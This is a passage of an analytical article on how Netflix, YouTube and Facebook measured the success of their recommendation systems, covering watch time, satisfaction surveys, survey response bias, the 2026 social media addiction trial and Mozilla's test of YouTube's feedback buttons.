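Suppose Netflix launched every change that showed a significant gain. For every 100 changes it would have launched based on the 63-day data, it would have launched 65 of them based on the forecast. The forecast would also have led it to launch about 17 changes that the 63-day data did not support. None of the changes the forecast favoured turned out to be significantly harmful.

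Zhang and colleagues argue that speed makes up for the missed launches. Netflix could run up to four times as many two-week tests as two-month tests, but would need only about 53% more to find the same total gains. This assumes that Netflix has enough good ideas to test, that extra tests take few resources, and that the gains from separate changes add up.

The study supports using shorter tests, but its long term is only 63 days. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so a forecast based on them would partly match that average even if they didn't predict the later days. Forecasting the measure also doesn't show whether it predicts who will still be a member a year later.

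A workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities also broadly supported short tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Netflix staff, reports wide agreement at the workshop that a change that helps in the short run seldom does harm in the long run. The exceptions included changes to signals of content quality or relevance. When Microsoft deliberately worsened Bing's search results, people at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often. Netflix's new rewards often change how the system measures quality, so they may be among the riskier cases. The paper also notes that retention is hard to measure in an ordinary test when subscribers decide whether to renew only about every 30 days.

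Netflix has since revised the success metric for some of its tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a new proxy metric that adds up several measures and a method for learning how to combine them from past experiments. The researchers applied different launch rules to 123 past A/B tests and estimated how much each rule would have improved the long-term metric in total. The new metric did better than the old one, and Netflix adopted it. By the time the paper appeared, Netflix had computed it for 257 tests.

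### Hours that matter more than others

Netflix's executives have also begun telling investors that hours are an incomplete measure. On an earnings call transcribed by Stock Alarm, co-chief executive Greg Peters said that when he joined about 20 years ago, the company described engagement with one number, "just flat hours". He said Netflix had since made about a dozen major revisions to that measure.

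Early in 2025, Netflix stopped reporting subscriber numbers every quarter and put more emphasis on engagement, according to StreamTV Insider. Netflix's *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported a 2% rise in viewing hours for the second half of 2025, but executives stressed that not all engagement was equal. In April 2026, the company announced that its main internal measure of quality had reached a record high. Its July letter divided engagement into quality, variety and quantity, and defined quality as how much members "enjoy and love a title".

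Live programmes show why Netflix might want to look beyond viewing hours. They have brought in many new members, but the company expects them to take just over 5% of its content spending in 2026 and provide only about 1% of viewing hours.

Netflix announced in its July letter that it would publish its detailed viewing report once a year instead of twice, and investors had reason to be suspicious of the timing. Members watched more than 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, only 2% more than a year earlier. Morningstar's *Netflix Earnings* pointed out that the company had repeatedly stressed engagement before calling it nuanced and offering less transparency. It saw this shift as the main reason the shares fell by a high single-digit percentage after hours.

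Netflix's interest in quality is more than an excuse for slow growth in viewing hours, because its engineers had published work on rewards for long-term satisfaction in 2023. Still, slow growth gives the company a motive to prefer another measure, and outsiders cannot check its measure of quality because the July letter gives no figure for it.

Peters claimed only "incremental progress" in Stratechery's *An Interview with Netflix CEO Greg Peters About Engagement and Warner Bros*. He said everyone has watched some television that changed their life and some that hardly mattered, but measuring the difference in a way that helps run the business is much harder. His interviewer replied that much of Netflix's value had come from having a lot of material to fill a lot of hours. If a member pays for Netflix mainly to have something on while she cooks, measuring how much she loves what she watches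 will underestimate the service's value to her.

### What a renewal leaves out

Retention would be an imperfect measure of satisfaction even if Netflix could forecast it perfectly. Memberships renew automatically, so a member who hasn't opened Netflix for two months but forgot to cancel still counts as retained. Another may keep paying out of habit, and someone who loved the service may leave because she lost her job.

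Shared accounts make renewals even harder to interpret. Netflix reported 325 million paid memberships in January 2026 and an audience approaching 1 billion people in July, or about three people per membership. Suppose a mother pays for an account because her children watch cartoons every afternoon. If Netflix improved her own recommendations, an A/B test based on retention might show no benefit, because she would have kept the account for her children anyway.

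## YouTube moves from clicks to watch time in 2012

Netflix can check its recommendations against cancellations, but most people watch YouTube for free, so an annoyed viewer has no membership to cancel. In 2011, YouTube judged its recommendations by views, and a click counted as a view even if the person gave up on the video within a minute. In 2012, YouTube began using watch time instead.

### A system built to maximise views

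Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, writes in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that in 2008 the site ranked videos by popularity on one "Trending" page. Someone who mostly watched cooking videos was shown the latest sport and music. Few people watched videos from that page, and most viewing came from searches or links on other sites.

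In 2011, YouTube launched a machine-learning system to improve its recommendations. Goodrow told Shubhi Tandon of Businessworld that its objective "was to maximise the number of video views". Views rose a lot, and at first the team was delighted. Goodrow compared the system to a rocket booster, saying it makes a product go much faster in whatever direction its engineers point it.

The team then looked at whole sessions, meaning everything one person watched in a visit, and found that some sessions with more views seemed to be the worst experiences. In one, a user searched for a boxing match. The top result's thumbnail seemed to show the fight, but the video was of somebody talking about it. The user gave up after 30 seconds or a minute, and clicked on four videos in all before reaching the match.

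That visit produced five views, while taking the user straight to the match would have produced one, so the failed search counted for five times as much as a successful one by YouTube's own measure. This could happen without anyone at YouTube intending it, because videos with misleading thumbnails attracted clicks and the system learned to recommend them more.

Goodrow has told versions of this story about a knockout punch and a Wimbledon match. They clearly explain the problem with aiming for clicks, but he doesn't say in any of them what share of sessions followed this pattern.

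### The changes of 2012

According to YouTube's announcement, *YouTube search, now optimized for time watched*, the company changed its suggested videos in March 2012 and was just beginning to change search. The archive of YouTube's creator blog (2012) dates the announcement to 12 October, a day after YouTube gave creators new reports on how long people watched their videos. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) instead says that both suggested videos and search changed on 15 March.

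Views fell by about 20% in a single day in March. Goodrow gave that figure to Business Insider, told Tandon it was almost 20%, and wrote in 2021 of "an immediate 20% drop in views". All three accounts come from him. "Everybody was going to have a heart attack!" he told Business Insider, because the whole company had been working to increase views.

The drop in views does not measure the share that had been worthless. If YouTube replaces ten one-minute clips with one ten-minute film, views fall by nine even if none of the clips misled anyone.

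YouTube gave its reasons in *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012). YouTube's search results and suggestions had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over those that kept people watching. It would now favour videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* dates the post to August, but a British copy of the blog dates it to 6 September.

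In the post, YouTube also said it wanted to become "the most important media in more people's lives". People watched more than 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day. More watching would also bring YouTube's partners more revenue. Business Insider explained that a longer view gives YouTube more chances to insert an advertisement.

YouTube reported that viewing time across the site rose immediately after the change. Goodrow told Tandon that it was the second-largest increase the company had seen, after the one that followed its move to Google's search system. Business Insider, citing Adweek, reported that average watch time had reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier. If that average is per view, most of the increase must have had other causes, because a 20% fall in views with total viewing time unchanged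 would raise the average by only 25%.

None of these figures measures satisfaction. YouTube wrote that if people watched more, "it signals to us that they're happier", but it had just built a system to make them watch more, so the increase could not show whether they were happier. Goodrow said that as many people visited the site as before, which is better evidence because it suggests that the new recommendations did not drive people away, at least at first.

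Watch time replaced views in the ranking and as the company's measure of success. The change badly hurt some creators. Goodrow remembered a caller who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, and who now feared he could not pay his mortgage.

Other creators tried to adapt, and in its 2012 post YouTube warned against two tactics it had heard about. Some people were shortening their videos so that a larger share of viewers would finish them. YouTube said this would not help, because it was looking at how much a video added to the whole session. Others were padding their videos to collect more minutes. YouTube said longer videos don't necessarily bring more watch time, because it is harder to hold people's attention for longer, and gave the example of a comedy sketch that drags on.

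Padding a video can still increase its watch time, so the warning against it is weaker than it sounds. If people watch 80% of a five-minute video on average, each view brings four minutes of watch time. If the creator stretches it to ten minutes and people watch only half, each view brings five minutes, even though the video is worse. The padded video loses that advantage only if enough people skip it or leave YouTube earlier as a result.

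### Predicting minutes from clicks

YouTube's 2012 posts did not explain how it predicted the minutes of viewing each video would bring. Four years later, Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) described the method YouTube was using by then in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*.

YouTube's system first picks a few hundred videos from millions and then ranks them, as Instagram's Explore does. The Morning Paper's summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), quotes the paper's statement that "we rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction". The engineers chose watch time because ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that people did not finish.

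The ranking model is a neural network that turns hundreds of facts about the video and the viewer into a score, s. The most important facts describe how that viewer has interacted with the same video and similar ones. The last step is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, in which e^s gives the odds of a yes. The odds of a click are the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click, so a 10% chance gives odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

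YouTube uses a version of logistic regression that weights each showing of a video that led to a click by how long the person then watched. Every other showing gets a weight of 1. Ordinary logistic regression would give every showing the same weight. If time is measured in minutes, one eight-minute view affects the training as much as eight one-minute views.

To see what this does to the odds, take N showings that look the same to the model, so that it has to give them all the same probability, q. Of these, k led to clicks, and the people who clicked watched for T minutes in total. Training looks for the value of q that maximises

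T × ln q + (N − k) × ln(1 − q)

Raising q increases the first term and reduces the second. The best value is the one at which these effects balance, where T/q = (N − k)/(1 − q). Rearranging gives the odds that the model learns:

q/(1 − q) = T/(N − k)

Without the weights, T would be replaced by k, and these would be the ordinary odds of a click. YouTube wants something slightly different, T/N, which is the average number of minutes per showing when showings without a click count as zero. If p is the share of showings that lead to a click, or k/N, then

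T/(N − k) = (T/N) × 1/(1 − p) ≈ (T/N) × (1 + p)

When clicks are rare, p is close to zero and the learned odds are close to the expected watch time. YouTube therefore ranks videos for a new visitor by e^s.

An invented example applies this to the boxing search.

| | Someone talking about the fight | The fight itself |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 100 | 100 |
| Clicks | 10 | 4 |
| Minutes watched per click | 1 | 8 |
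| Ordinary odds of a click | 10/90 = 0.11 | 4/96 = 0.04 |
| Odds weighted by minutes | 10/90 = 0.11 | 32/96 = 0.33 |
| True minutes per showing | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The talking video ranks first by clicks, but the fight ranks first by weighted odds. The odds are slightly too high for both videos, by 11% for the talking video and 4% for the fight. The error is larger for the talking video because more people clicked on it.

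The error becomes serious when clicks are common. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* derives the method step by step and tests it on simulated data. When about one showing in a thousand led to a click, the learned odds and the true average watch time were both 0.058. When half did, the learned odds were 12.6, twice the true average of 6.3.

An error of that kind moves the system back towards rewarding clicks. Suppose that half the people shown one video click on it and watch for two minutes, while a tenth of those shown another click and watch for twelve. The second video brings more minutes per showing, 1.2 against 1.0, but its learned odds are only 1.33 against 2.0, so the system ranks it below the first. The error matters little on a page of suggestions where people ignore nearly everything they see.

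The method also needs people to choose whether to click. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out that clicks are missing or unreliable in a full-screen feed that plays each video automatically. Some short-video platforms therefore replace the click with another rare event, such as watching beyond a set length of time.

In their 2016 paper, Covington and his co-authors weighted each click by the time spent on that video alone, whereas YouTube had said in its 2012 post that it would also consider the views that followed. A short video that leads someone into an hour of good viewing would do well under the 2012 description, but its 2016 weight would reflect only the few minutes spent on the video itself.

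### False promises, regret and long videos

Watch time is a better measure than clicks when a title or thumbnail is misleading. People who clicked to see a fight leave when they see a man in his living room, so the video's predicted watch time falls. Goodrow told Tandon that most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles started to disappear.

Watch time only partly corrects for misleading videos, because the formula has no negative terms. Half a minute wasted on the wrong video still counts in its favour, though less than ten minutes spent on the right one would. A video that promises a secret in its title and withholds it until the end may also get more watch time than an honest video that gives the answer at once.

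Goodrow argued for watch time on the grounds that "people's time is precious to them", so they would not give YouTube more of it unless they were getting more value. This reasoning suits someone who picks one film for the evening and finishes it. It works less well late at night, when people can keep watching without deciding to. In 2021, Goodrow wrote that "not all watchtime is equal" and admitted to having stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. A system aiming for watch time would have counted those hours as a success. Watch time also includes minutes when a video plays and nobody is watching, just as Netflix's viewing data includes background television.

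A subtler problem is that weighting clicks by watch time can favor a longer video that is no more useful. Suppose a two-minute video shows how to fix a dripping tap straight away, and a fifteen-minute video reaches the same repair in the ninth minute. If ten people in a hundred click on the short one and watch all of it, its weighted odds are 20/90, or 0.22. If eight in a hundred click on the long one and stay for nine minutes, its odds are 72/92, or 0.78. The long video scores higher, even though its viewers spent seven more minutes to get the same repair.

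Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, provides some evidence of this effect at scale. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, examined more than 20 billion records and found that people watched longer videos for longer. Over 11 months, the app also showed people more and more long videos. Zhan and colleagues attribute this increase to the app's goal of increasing watch time. They add that YouTube's method can favor long videos even more, because they tend to get larger weights in training. The increase could have other causes, such as creators uploading more long videos, and the findings from Kuaishou may not apply to YouTube.

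Zhan and colleagues' remedy was to compare each view with other views of videos of similar length. Forty seconds might be a long time for a one-minute video but a short time for a ten-minute one. The model learns to predict where a view will rank within its group, then converts that rank back into seconds. This made the predictions more accurate, and Kuaishou adopted the method. But the app's recommendations still aimed for watch time, and a typical view of a ten-minute video still converts into more seconds than a typical view of a one-minute video. The researchers consider that difference natural and deliberately keep it.

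Ranking videos by predicted watch time can fail even to increase total viewing. Goodrow wrote that in 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos appearing on people's home pages and took steps to demote them. Total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on these videos. The ranking had therefore been favouring videos that reduced total viewing, possibly because people who watched them came back less often or watched less afterwards.

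YouTube no longer claims that watch time is enough. It has added satisfaction surveys, and PPC Land quotes Beaupré, a director at YouTube, as saying that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value".

### A billion hours a day

While it still relied on watch time, YouTube set a "big, hairy, audacious goal," as it called it, of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. It had reported 4 billion hours a month in 2012, or about 133 million a day, so viewing had to grow seven- or eightfold. By July 2015, according to Business Insider's unnamed source, people were watching more than 500 million hours a day. YouTube then had about 18 months to double its viewing, which required growth of nearly 60% a year.

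It was growing at about that rate. Goodrow told Tandon that hours watched had risen by 60% in a year and the number of people watching each day by 40%. If the two figures cover the same period, the average daily viewer was watching about 14% more, and most of the growth came from more viewers. A rising total is therefore weak evidence either that YouTube was hooking people or that they were satisfied.

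YouTube passed the mark. When Goodrow appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast, the host said YouTube had about 1.9 billion users, who watched more than a billion hours a day. That is roughly half an hour each on average, though some people watch for most of the evening.

Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff and built its recommendation software. An engineer with an idea for saving viewers time by finding the right video sooner would have had to argue against the company's main goal of increasing watch time.

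### The Los Angeles trial

The billion-hour goal became evidence in a Los Angeles trial in early 2026. A 20-year-old Californian, whom the court identified as Kaley G.M., was suing YouTube and Meta, which owns Instagram. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with her before the trial.

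Goodrow, by then a vice president, testified for several hours. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed him company documents in which viewer engagement was a priority, and pointed out that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price. "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," Goodrow answered, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*. "It's designed to give people the most value."

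Lanier took Goodrow through features YouTube had added, including recommendations, videos that start automatically and a version for children, and argued that they drew people onto a "treadmill of continuous checking". He also produced internal documents citing outside research on the harm of watching too much. Goodrow replied that YouTube did not want anybody to be addicted and that it regarded endless scrolling as a failure, since people should find what they want quickly. He agreed that children should not lose sleep over YouTube, and said this was why it offered viewing timers and reminders to take breaks. Goodrow testified that his own children spent five to six hours a day on the platforms and that he thought it was "very good" for them, according to ABA Journal's *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily*.

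Goodrow's answer is hard to square with what YouTube wrote in 2012, when it told creators that it was favouring videos that increased the time people spent on the site. The goal was set in hours, and an hour that a viewer regretted counted as much as any other, though Goodrow could say that YouTube only ever wanted time as a sign of value. His answer fits YouTube better in 2026, after the company had added surveys and other signals.

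On 25 March 2026, the jury found both companies liable for negligence and for failing to warn users of the risks. It found that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

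The documents and testimony show what YouTube was aiming for, but the verdict adds little to the evidence about how well watch time tracks what people value. The jury did not have to decide whether watch time measures satisfaction. YouTube could have been careless towards a six-year-old even if watch time is a fair guide to what most adults enjoy. Watch time could also be a poor guide without causing an injury for which a court would award damages.

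Both companies asked for a new trial, arguing that Section 230 shielded them from the claims. That American law generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June. According to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*, she ruled that the law does not address the companies' design choices, and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. She also wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed Kaley regardless of what she saw on it. YouTube filed a notice of appeal on 13 July, less than a week after Meta. Kaley's case was the first of at least nine planned trials, drawn from thousands of similar claims before the same judge.

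## YouTube adds satisfaction surveys to watch time

Watch time measures how long people stay with a video, but people sometimes stay with videos they don't think much of. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared more than two million survey ratings with viewing records from an unnamed platform. People who gave higher ratings had typically watched more of the item. But the share watched varied widely among people who gave the same rating, and people who had watched about the same share gave quite different ratings.

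Goodrow gave a similar reason for changing YouTube's recommendations. In his 2021 post for YouTube, he wrote that the company did not want viewers "regretting the videos they spend time watching". YouTube therefore began asking some viewers what they thought of the videos they had watched.

### When the change happened

A YouTube spokeswoman quoted in Bergen and Shaw's 2019 Bloomberg report, *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, said that the company changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The date is the company's own claim, made three years later. Also in 2016, Google engineers published a paper explaining how YouTube predicted watch time. Both accounts can be true if YouTube added satisfaction to its ranking after the engineers wrote the paper, or used it alongside their model.

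Bergen and Shaw reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that YouTube had introduced two new internal metrics for success in the previous two years. One counted all the time people spent on YouTube, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones.

YouTube had not yet decided how to calculate quality watch time, although the same people said that both metrics already affected search results, advertising and payments to creators. The company declined to comment on the metrics or to say whether it had abandoned watch time. Two years later, Goodrow described a measure called "valued watchtime". It may be a finished version of quality watch time, but he didn't mention the earlier name.

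### Counting the minutes people rate highly

YouTube asks viewers to rate videos they have watched on a scale of one to five stars. It asks viewers who give one or two stars what was wrong, and those who give four or five why they liked the video, for example because it was inspirational or meaningful. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as valued watch time.

YouTube uses a model to predict the missing survey ratings. To check the model, YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training data and compares them with the predictions.

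Goodrow's post doesn't give a formula for combining ratings and minutes. The simplest method would be to multiply the minutes someone is likely to watch by the chance that they would give the video four or five stars. This invented example uses that method and is not YouTube's formula.

| | Expected minutes | Chance of 4 or 5 stars | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
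| Tap repair | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Longer celebrity gossip | 20 | 0.3 | 6.0 |

Ranking by valued minutes instead of watch time alone moves the repair lesson ahead of the ten-minute gossip video. But a twenty-minute gossip video with the same chance of a high rating as the shorter one would rank above both. Multiplying watch time by satisfaction reduces the advantage of long videos but doesn't remove it.

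YouTube also adjusts how much a signal counts for each person. If someone shares every video they watch, including those they rate one or two stars, the system learns to give their shares little weight. Goodrow didn't say how accurate the predicted ratings were. On another platform mentioned earlier, such predictions correlated at only about 0.2 with real answers.

### Predicting clicks and likes together

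A system that aims for both engagement and satisfaction has to predict several things about each video. In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019) described how Google engineers did this for the suggestions beside a YouTube video. They argued that no single behaviour, such as clicking, rating or commenting, reflects a video's true value to the user. Their engagement objectives included clicks and time spent, and their satisfaction objectives included likes and dismissals. The system combined the predictions into one score.

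A single neural network can make all these predictions, but training it to predict clicks better may make it worse at predicting likes. Zhao and colleagues used a design called a multi-gate mixture of experts to reduce this conflict. The network contains several smaller networks, called "experts", and each prediction has its own gate that sets how much weight each expert gets. For example, the click prediction might rely mostly on an expert that has learned about titles, while the like prediction relies more on one that has learned about the viewer's favourite channels.

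Like Netflix's viewing data, YouTube's clicks partly reflect where the company placed each item. Zhao and colleagues added a small second network that estimates how much a video's position in the list affects its odds of being clicked. If a video in first place has click odds of 0.10, and first place alone doubles the odds, the main network should learn odds of 0.05 for the video itself. The system uses the main network's estimate when it ranks new suggestions.

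Zhao and colleagues reported substantial improvements in recommendation quality. Their paper does not disclose the exact objective function, as Elfrink (2019) noted in *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*, so outsiders could not reproduce the ranking from it. Likes and dismissals are weak evidence about most viewers, who seldom press either button. Surveys can reach these viewers if they answer.

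### The 2% who answer

In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, presented in 2020, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues reported that people answered only about 2% of the surveys on one large Google system, which they don't name either. Response rates were higher where ratings were higher, so the answers overstated how satisfied people were.

Suppose 1,000 viewers liked a video and 1,000 didn't, and 3% of the first group answer the survey but only 1% of the second. The platform would receive 30 good ratings and 10 bad ones, and would conclude that the video satisfied 75% of its viewers, although the true figure is 50%.

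The researchers correct for this with inverse propensity weighting, which gives each answer a weight of 1 divided by the chance that the person would respond. In the example, each good rating gets a weight of 1/0.03, or about 33, and each bad one gets 1/0.01, or 100. Each group then counts as 1,000 viewers again.

The platform doesn't know these chances, so a second model has to estimate them from facts about the user, the item and the context, such as the device and the time of day. People who didn't respond left no ratings for it to use. If two viewers look the same in the data, but one liked the video and answers the survey while the other disliked it and ignores the survey, the model gives both the same chance of responding, and the weights don't correct for the missing bad rating. The researchers also capped the weights to keep training stable, and they acknowledge that this leaves some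 bias.

In an A/B test against a satisfaction model without the weights, Christakopoulou and her co-authors found that the weights, though an imperfect correction, significantly reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. Such engagement fell most in the groups of users with the lowest response rates and rose slightly in the group with the highest. The original model had been worse at serving people who rarely answered surveys.

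### Training on answers nobody gave

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller version of the workshop paper published four years earlier. Besides comparing survey answers with viewing records, the researchers put predicted satisfaction into the reward from which a recommendation system learns. The surveys used a five-point scale on which four and five counted as satisfied, as in Goodrow's account of YouTube.

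Their system uses a learning method called REINFORCE, which makes a recommendation more likely in future if a high reward followed it. The existing system's reward depended only on engagement. The new reward multiplies engagement by p, the predicted chance that the user was satisfied, but only when that chance is high enough:

reward = engagement × p if p is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise

If engagement is measured in minutes, the repair lesson in the earlier example still scores 4.8, while both gossip videos score zero regardless of length. The threshold heavily penalizes videos just below it. A twelve-minute film with a 0.7 chance of satisfying the viewer scores zero, although multiplying 12 by 0.7 would give it 8.4. When the researchers tested simple multiplication, it reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement, whereas the version with the threshold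 did.

Predicting the missing ratings was difficult partly because most of the real ones were high, so a model could look accurate by predicting a high rating every time. The researchers got the best results by giving low ratings three or five times as much weight in training. They also first trained the recommender on engagement alone, and added predicted satisfaction only once those predictions were good enough.

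A model given only the user's history and context predicted ratings as well as one given only the item, its creator and how long the user had spent on it. A model given all this information did better than either. Some people may give higher ratings than others, and a model can improve its accuracy by identifying them. But knowing that someone is a generous rater doesn't help a platform choose between two videos for that person.

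Time spent also remained useful for predicting survey answers, so the predictions are partly based on the behaviour they are supposed to correct. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) similarly criticises most existing ways of modelling satisfaction for still depending on behavioural proxies, strong assumptions about causes, or past data.

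Christakopoulou and colleagues tested the new reward for over a month against the engagement-only version.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement, as estimated by a separate model | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement, as estimated by the same separate model | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
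| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The first two results depend on predictions of what users would have answered. The model that made these predictions was separate from the one that supplied the reward, but both predicted survey answers, so they could share some errors. Users' actual answers moved in the same direction, although the researchers don't state whether those changes were statistically significant. The changes in likes, dislikes and dismissals are better independent evidence, because the satisfaction model in the reward used none of them.

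The gains were small, but the researchers had changed only one of several programs that select candidate videos, and a separate model still ranked them. The results support using predicted satisfaction in training. They don't show whether users would still be glad months later that they had watched those videos, and ratings of single videos can't measure regret about a whole evening of watching.

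### When viewers are satisfied with falsehoods

A viewer can give five stars to a video that is wrong. Goodrow gave the example of someone who is very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, and wrote that YouTube still didn't want to recommend those videos. Improving the survey wouldn't solve this problem, because the survey measures whether viewers valued a video, not whether it is true.

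In 2019, YouTube began to demote what it calls borderline content, videos that come close to breaking its rules. Examples include videos that claim the moon landing was faked or that orange juice can cure cancer. Human evaluators use published guidelines to judge whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. Certified experts, such as doctors, help with health information. YouTube trains software on these judgements and applies it to every video on the site. For news and information, it also promotes videos that evaluators consider authoritative. These judgements can outweigh clicks, watch time and survey answers.

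The company reported that American viewers then spent 70% less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. By 2021, it said that borderline viewing from recommendations was well under 1% of all views, and it aimed to get this below 0.5%. YouTube decides which videos are borderline, so these figures would miss any false or extreme videos that its evaluators and software failed to recognise. The 70% figure also leaves out viewing through searches, links and subscriptions.

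Goodrow argued that borderline videos satisfied only a very small portion of viewers. That is a weaker safeguard against recommending them than it may seem, because a personalised system can show a video to just the few people likely to enjoy it. If one person in a hundred loves flat-Earth videos, a model that predicts ratings well will learn to identify that person.

Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, made a similar point to Bergen and Shaw about judging videos by their viewers' feedback. She had looked at the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, and found more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Feedback can also be unfairly negative. When YouTube released its review of the year in December 2018, huge numbers of people disliked the video to protest against the company's policies towards creators. A satisfaction model that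 used those dislikes at face value would have counted anger at YouTube as dissatisfaction with the video.

### Mozilla tests the feedback buttons

Viewers can also complain without a survey by pressing "Dislike", "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", or by removing a video from their watch history. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested whether these actions reduced unwanted recommendations. Both researchers worked for Mozilla, a non-profit whose company develops the Firefox browser.

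In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. In four of them, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the four kinds of feedback. In the fifth, the button did nothing, and the sixth had no button. The inactive button made the comparison fairer, because people who reject videos may get different recommendations than those who never do.

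The study covered 22,722 people and about 568 million recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022. Only 6,147 of the people rejected a video, with an average of about five rejections each. Mozilla counted a later recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had rejected. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of videos, and a model trained on their judgements assessed the rest of the roughly 163 million pairs.

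Deccan Herald's *YouTube's dislike button rarely shifts recommendations, researchers say* gives the results:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Reduction in bad recommendations |
|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |

These are relative reductions. If people with the inactive button received 100 bad recommendations, a similar group whose button sent a dislike would receive about 88. In January, one participant asked YouTube not to recommend videos like one of a cow in pain with a damaged hoof. In March, YouTube recommended another graphic hoof video.

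YouTube replied that its controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints because that could create echo chambers. It also said that Mozilla had not considered how its systems work, and that its own surveys showed people were generally satisfied with their recommendations.

The reply is partly persuasive, because someone who dislikes one badly made cookery video may still want better ones, which Mozilla could count as bad recommendations. Mozilla conceded that a single rejection perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic, and that what people watched afterwards might justify similar suggestions. Its volunteers also weren't typical of YouTube's users. But general satisfaction doesn't show that the buttons work. "Not interested" sounds like a request for fewer such videos, and an 11% reduction is a poor response to it. Mozilla did not test survey answers, which may affect recommendations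 more or less than the buttons do.

### YouTube's signals in 2026

In June 2026, YouTube's *Recommendations* page still listed satisfaction surveys among its signals, along with viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes and subscriptions. YouTube also said it considers a channel's reputation and quality, and uses external evaluators to understand how an average viewer might perceive a video. The page didn't use the term "valued watchtime" or give the weight of any signal.

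YouTube's engineers have also changed how they combine predictions of viewers' behaviour into a ranking. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes a system, fully launched on YouTube, that learns how to combine them, whereas Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou used formulas designed by their engineers. The system's stated goal is to choose a whole list of videos that maximises long-term satisfaction, but its inputs still include predictions of clicks and of how long people watch after clicking.

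*Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (September 2026) covers more recent work on the suggestions beside a video. Engineers trained the model to make four extra predictions, including whether someone would like or dislike a video or subscribe. The ranking doesn't use these predictions directly, but learning to make them improved the ones it does use, and live tests showed significant gains. The engineers measured those gains across all of YouTube, because extra viewing from the sidebar may replace viewing from the home page or Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed.

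## How Facebook built its points for meaningful interactions in 2018

By 2016 Facebook, like YouTube, was asking users to rate individual items and using their answers in its ranking. In January 2018 it gave priority instead to contact between people. It called comments, reshares, reactions and similar exchanges "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and assigned them points, with a long comment worth as much as 30 likes.

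Facebook announced the change but did not publish the points. Reporters did so in 2021, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had disclosed to American regulators and Congress. Outsiders still don't have the full record. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin released three parts of an internal series explaining the metric but withheld two others, which they said contained sensitive information about the company.

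### What Facebook measured before

Facebook's main feed, then called News Feed, had long relied on likes, clicks, comments and shares. In June 2015, Facebook added viewing time. Yu and Tas (2015), in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*, explained that people may want to read about a serious news event but not like it or comment on it. Facebook looked for posts that held a person's attention for much longer than most others in the same feed. Counting seconds alone would not work, because someone might spend ten seconds on a post while waiting for a slow connection.

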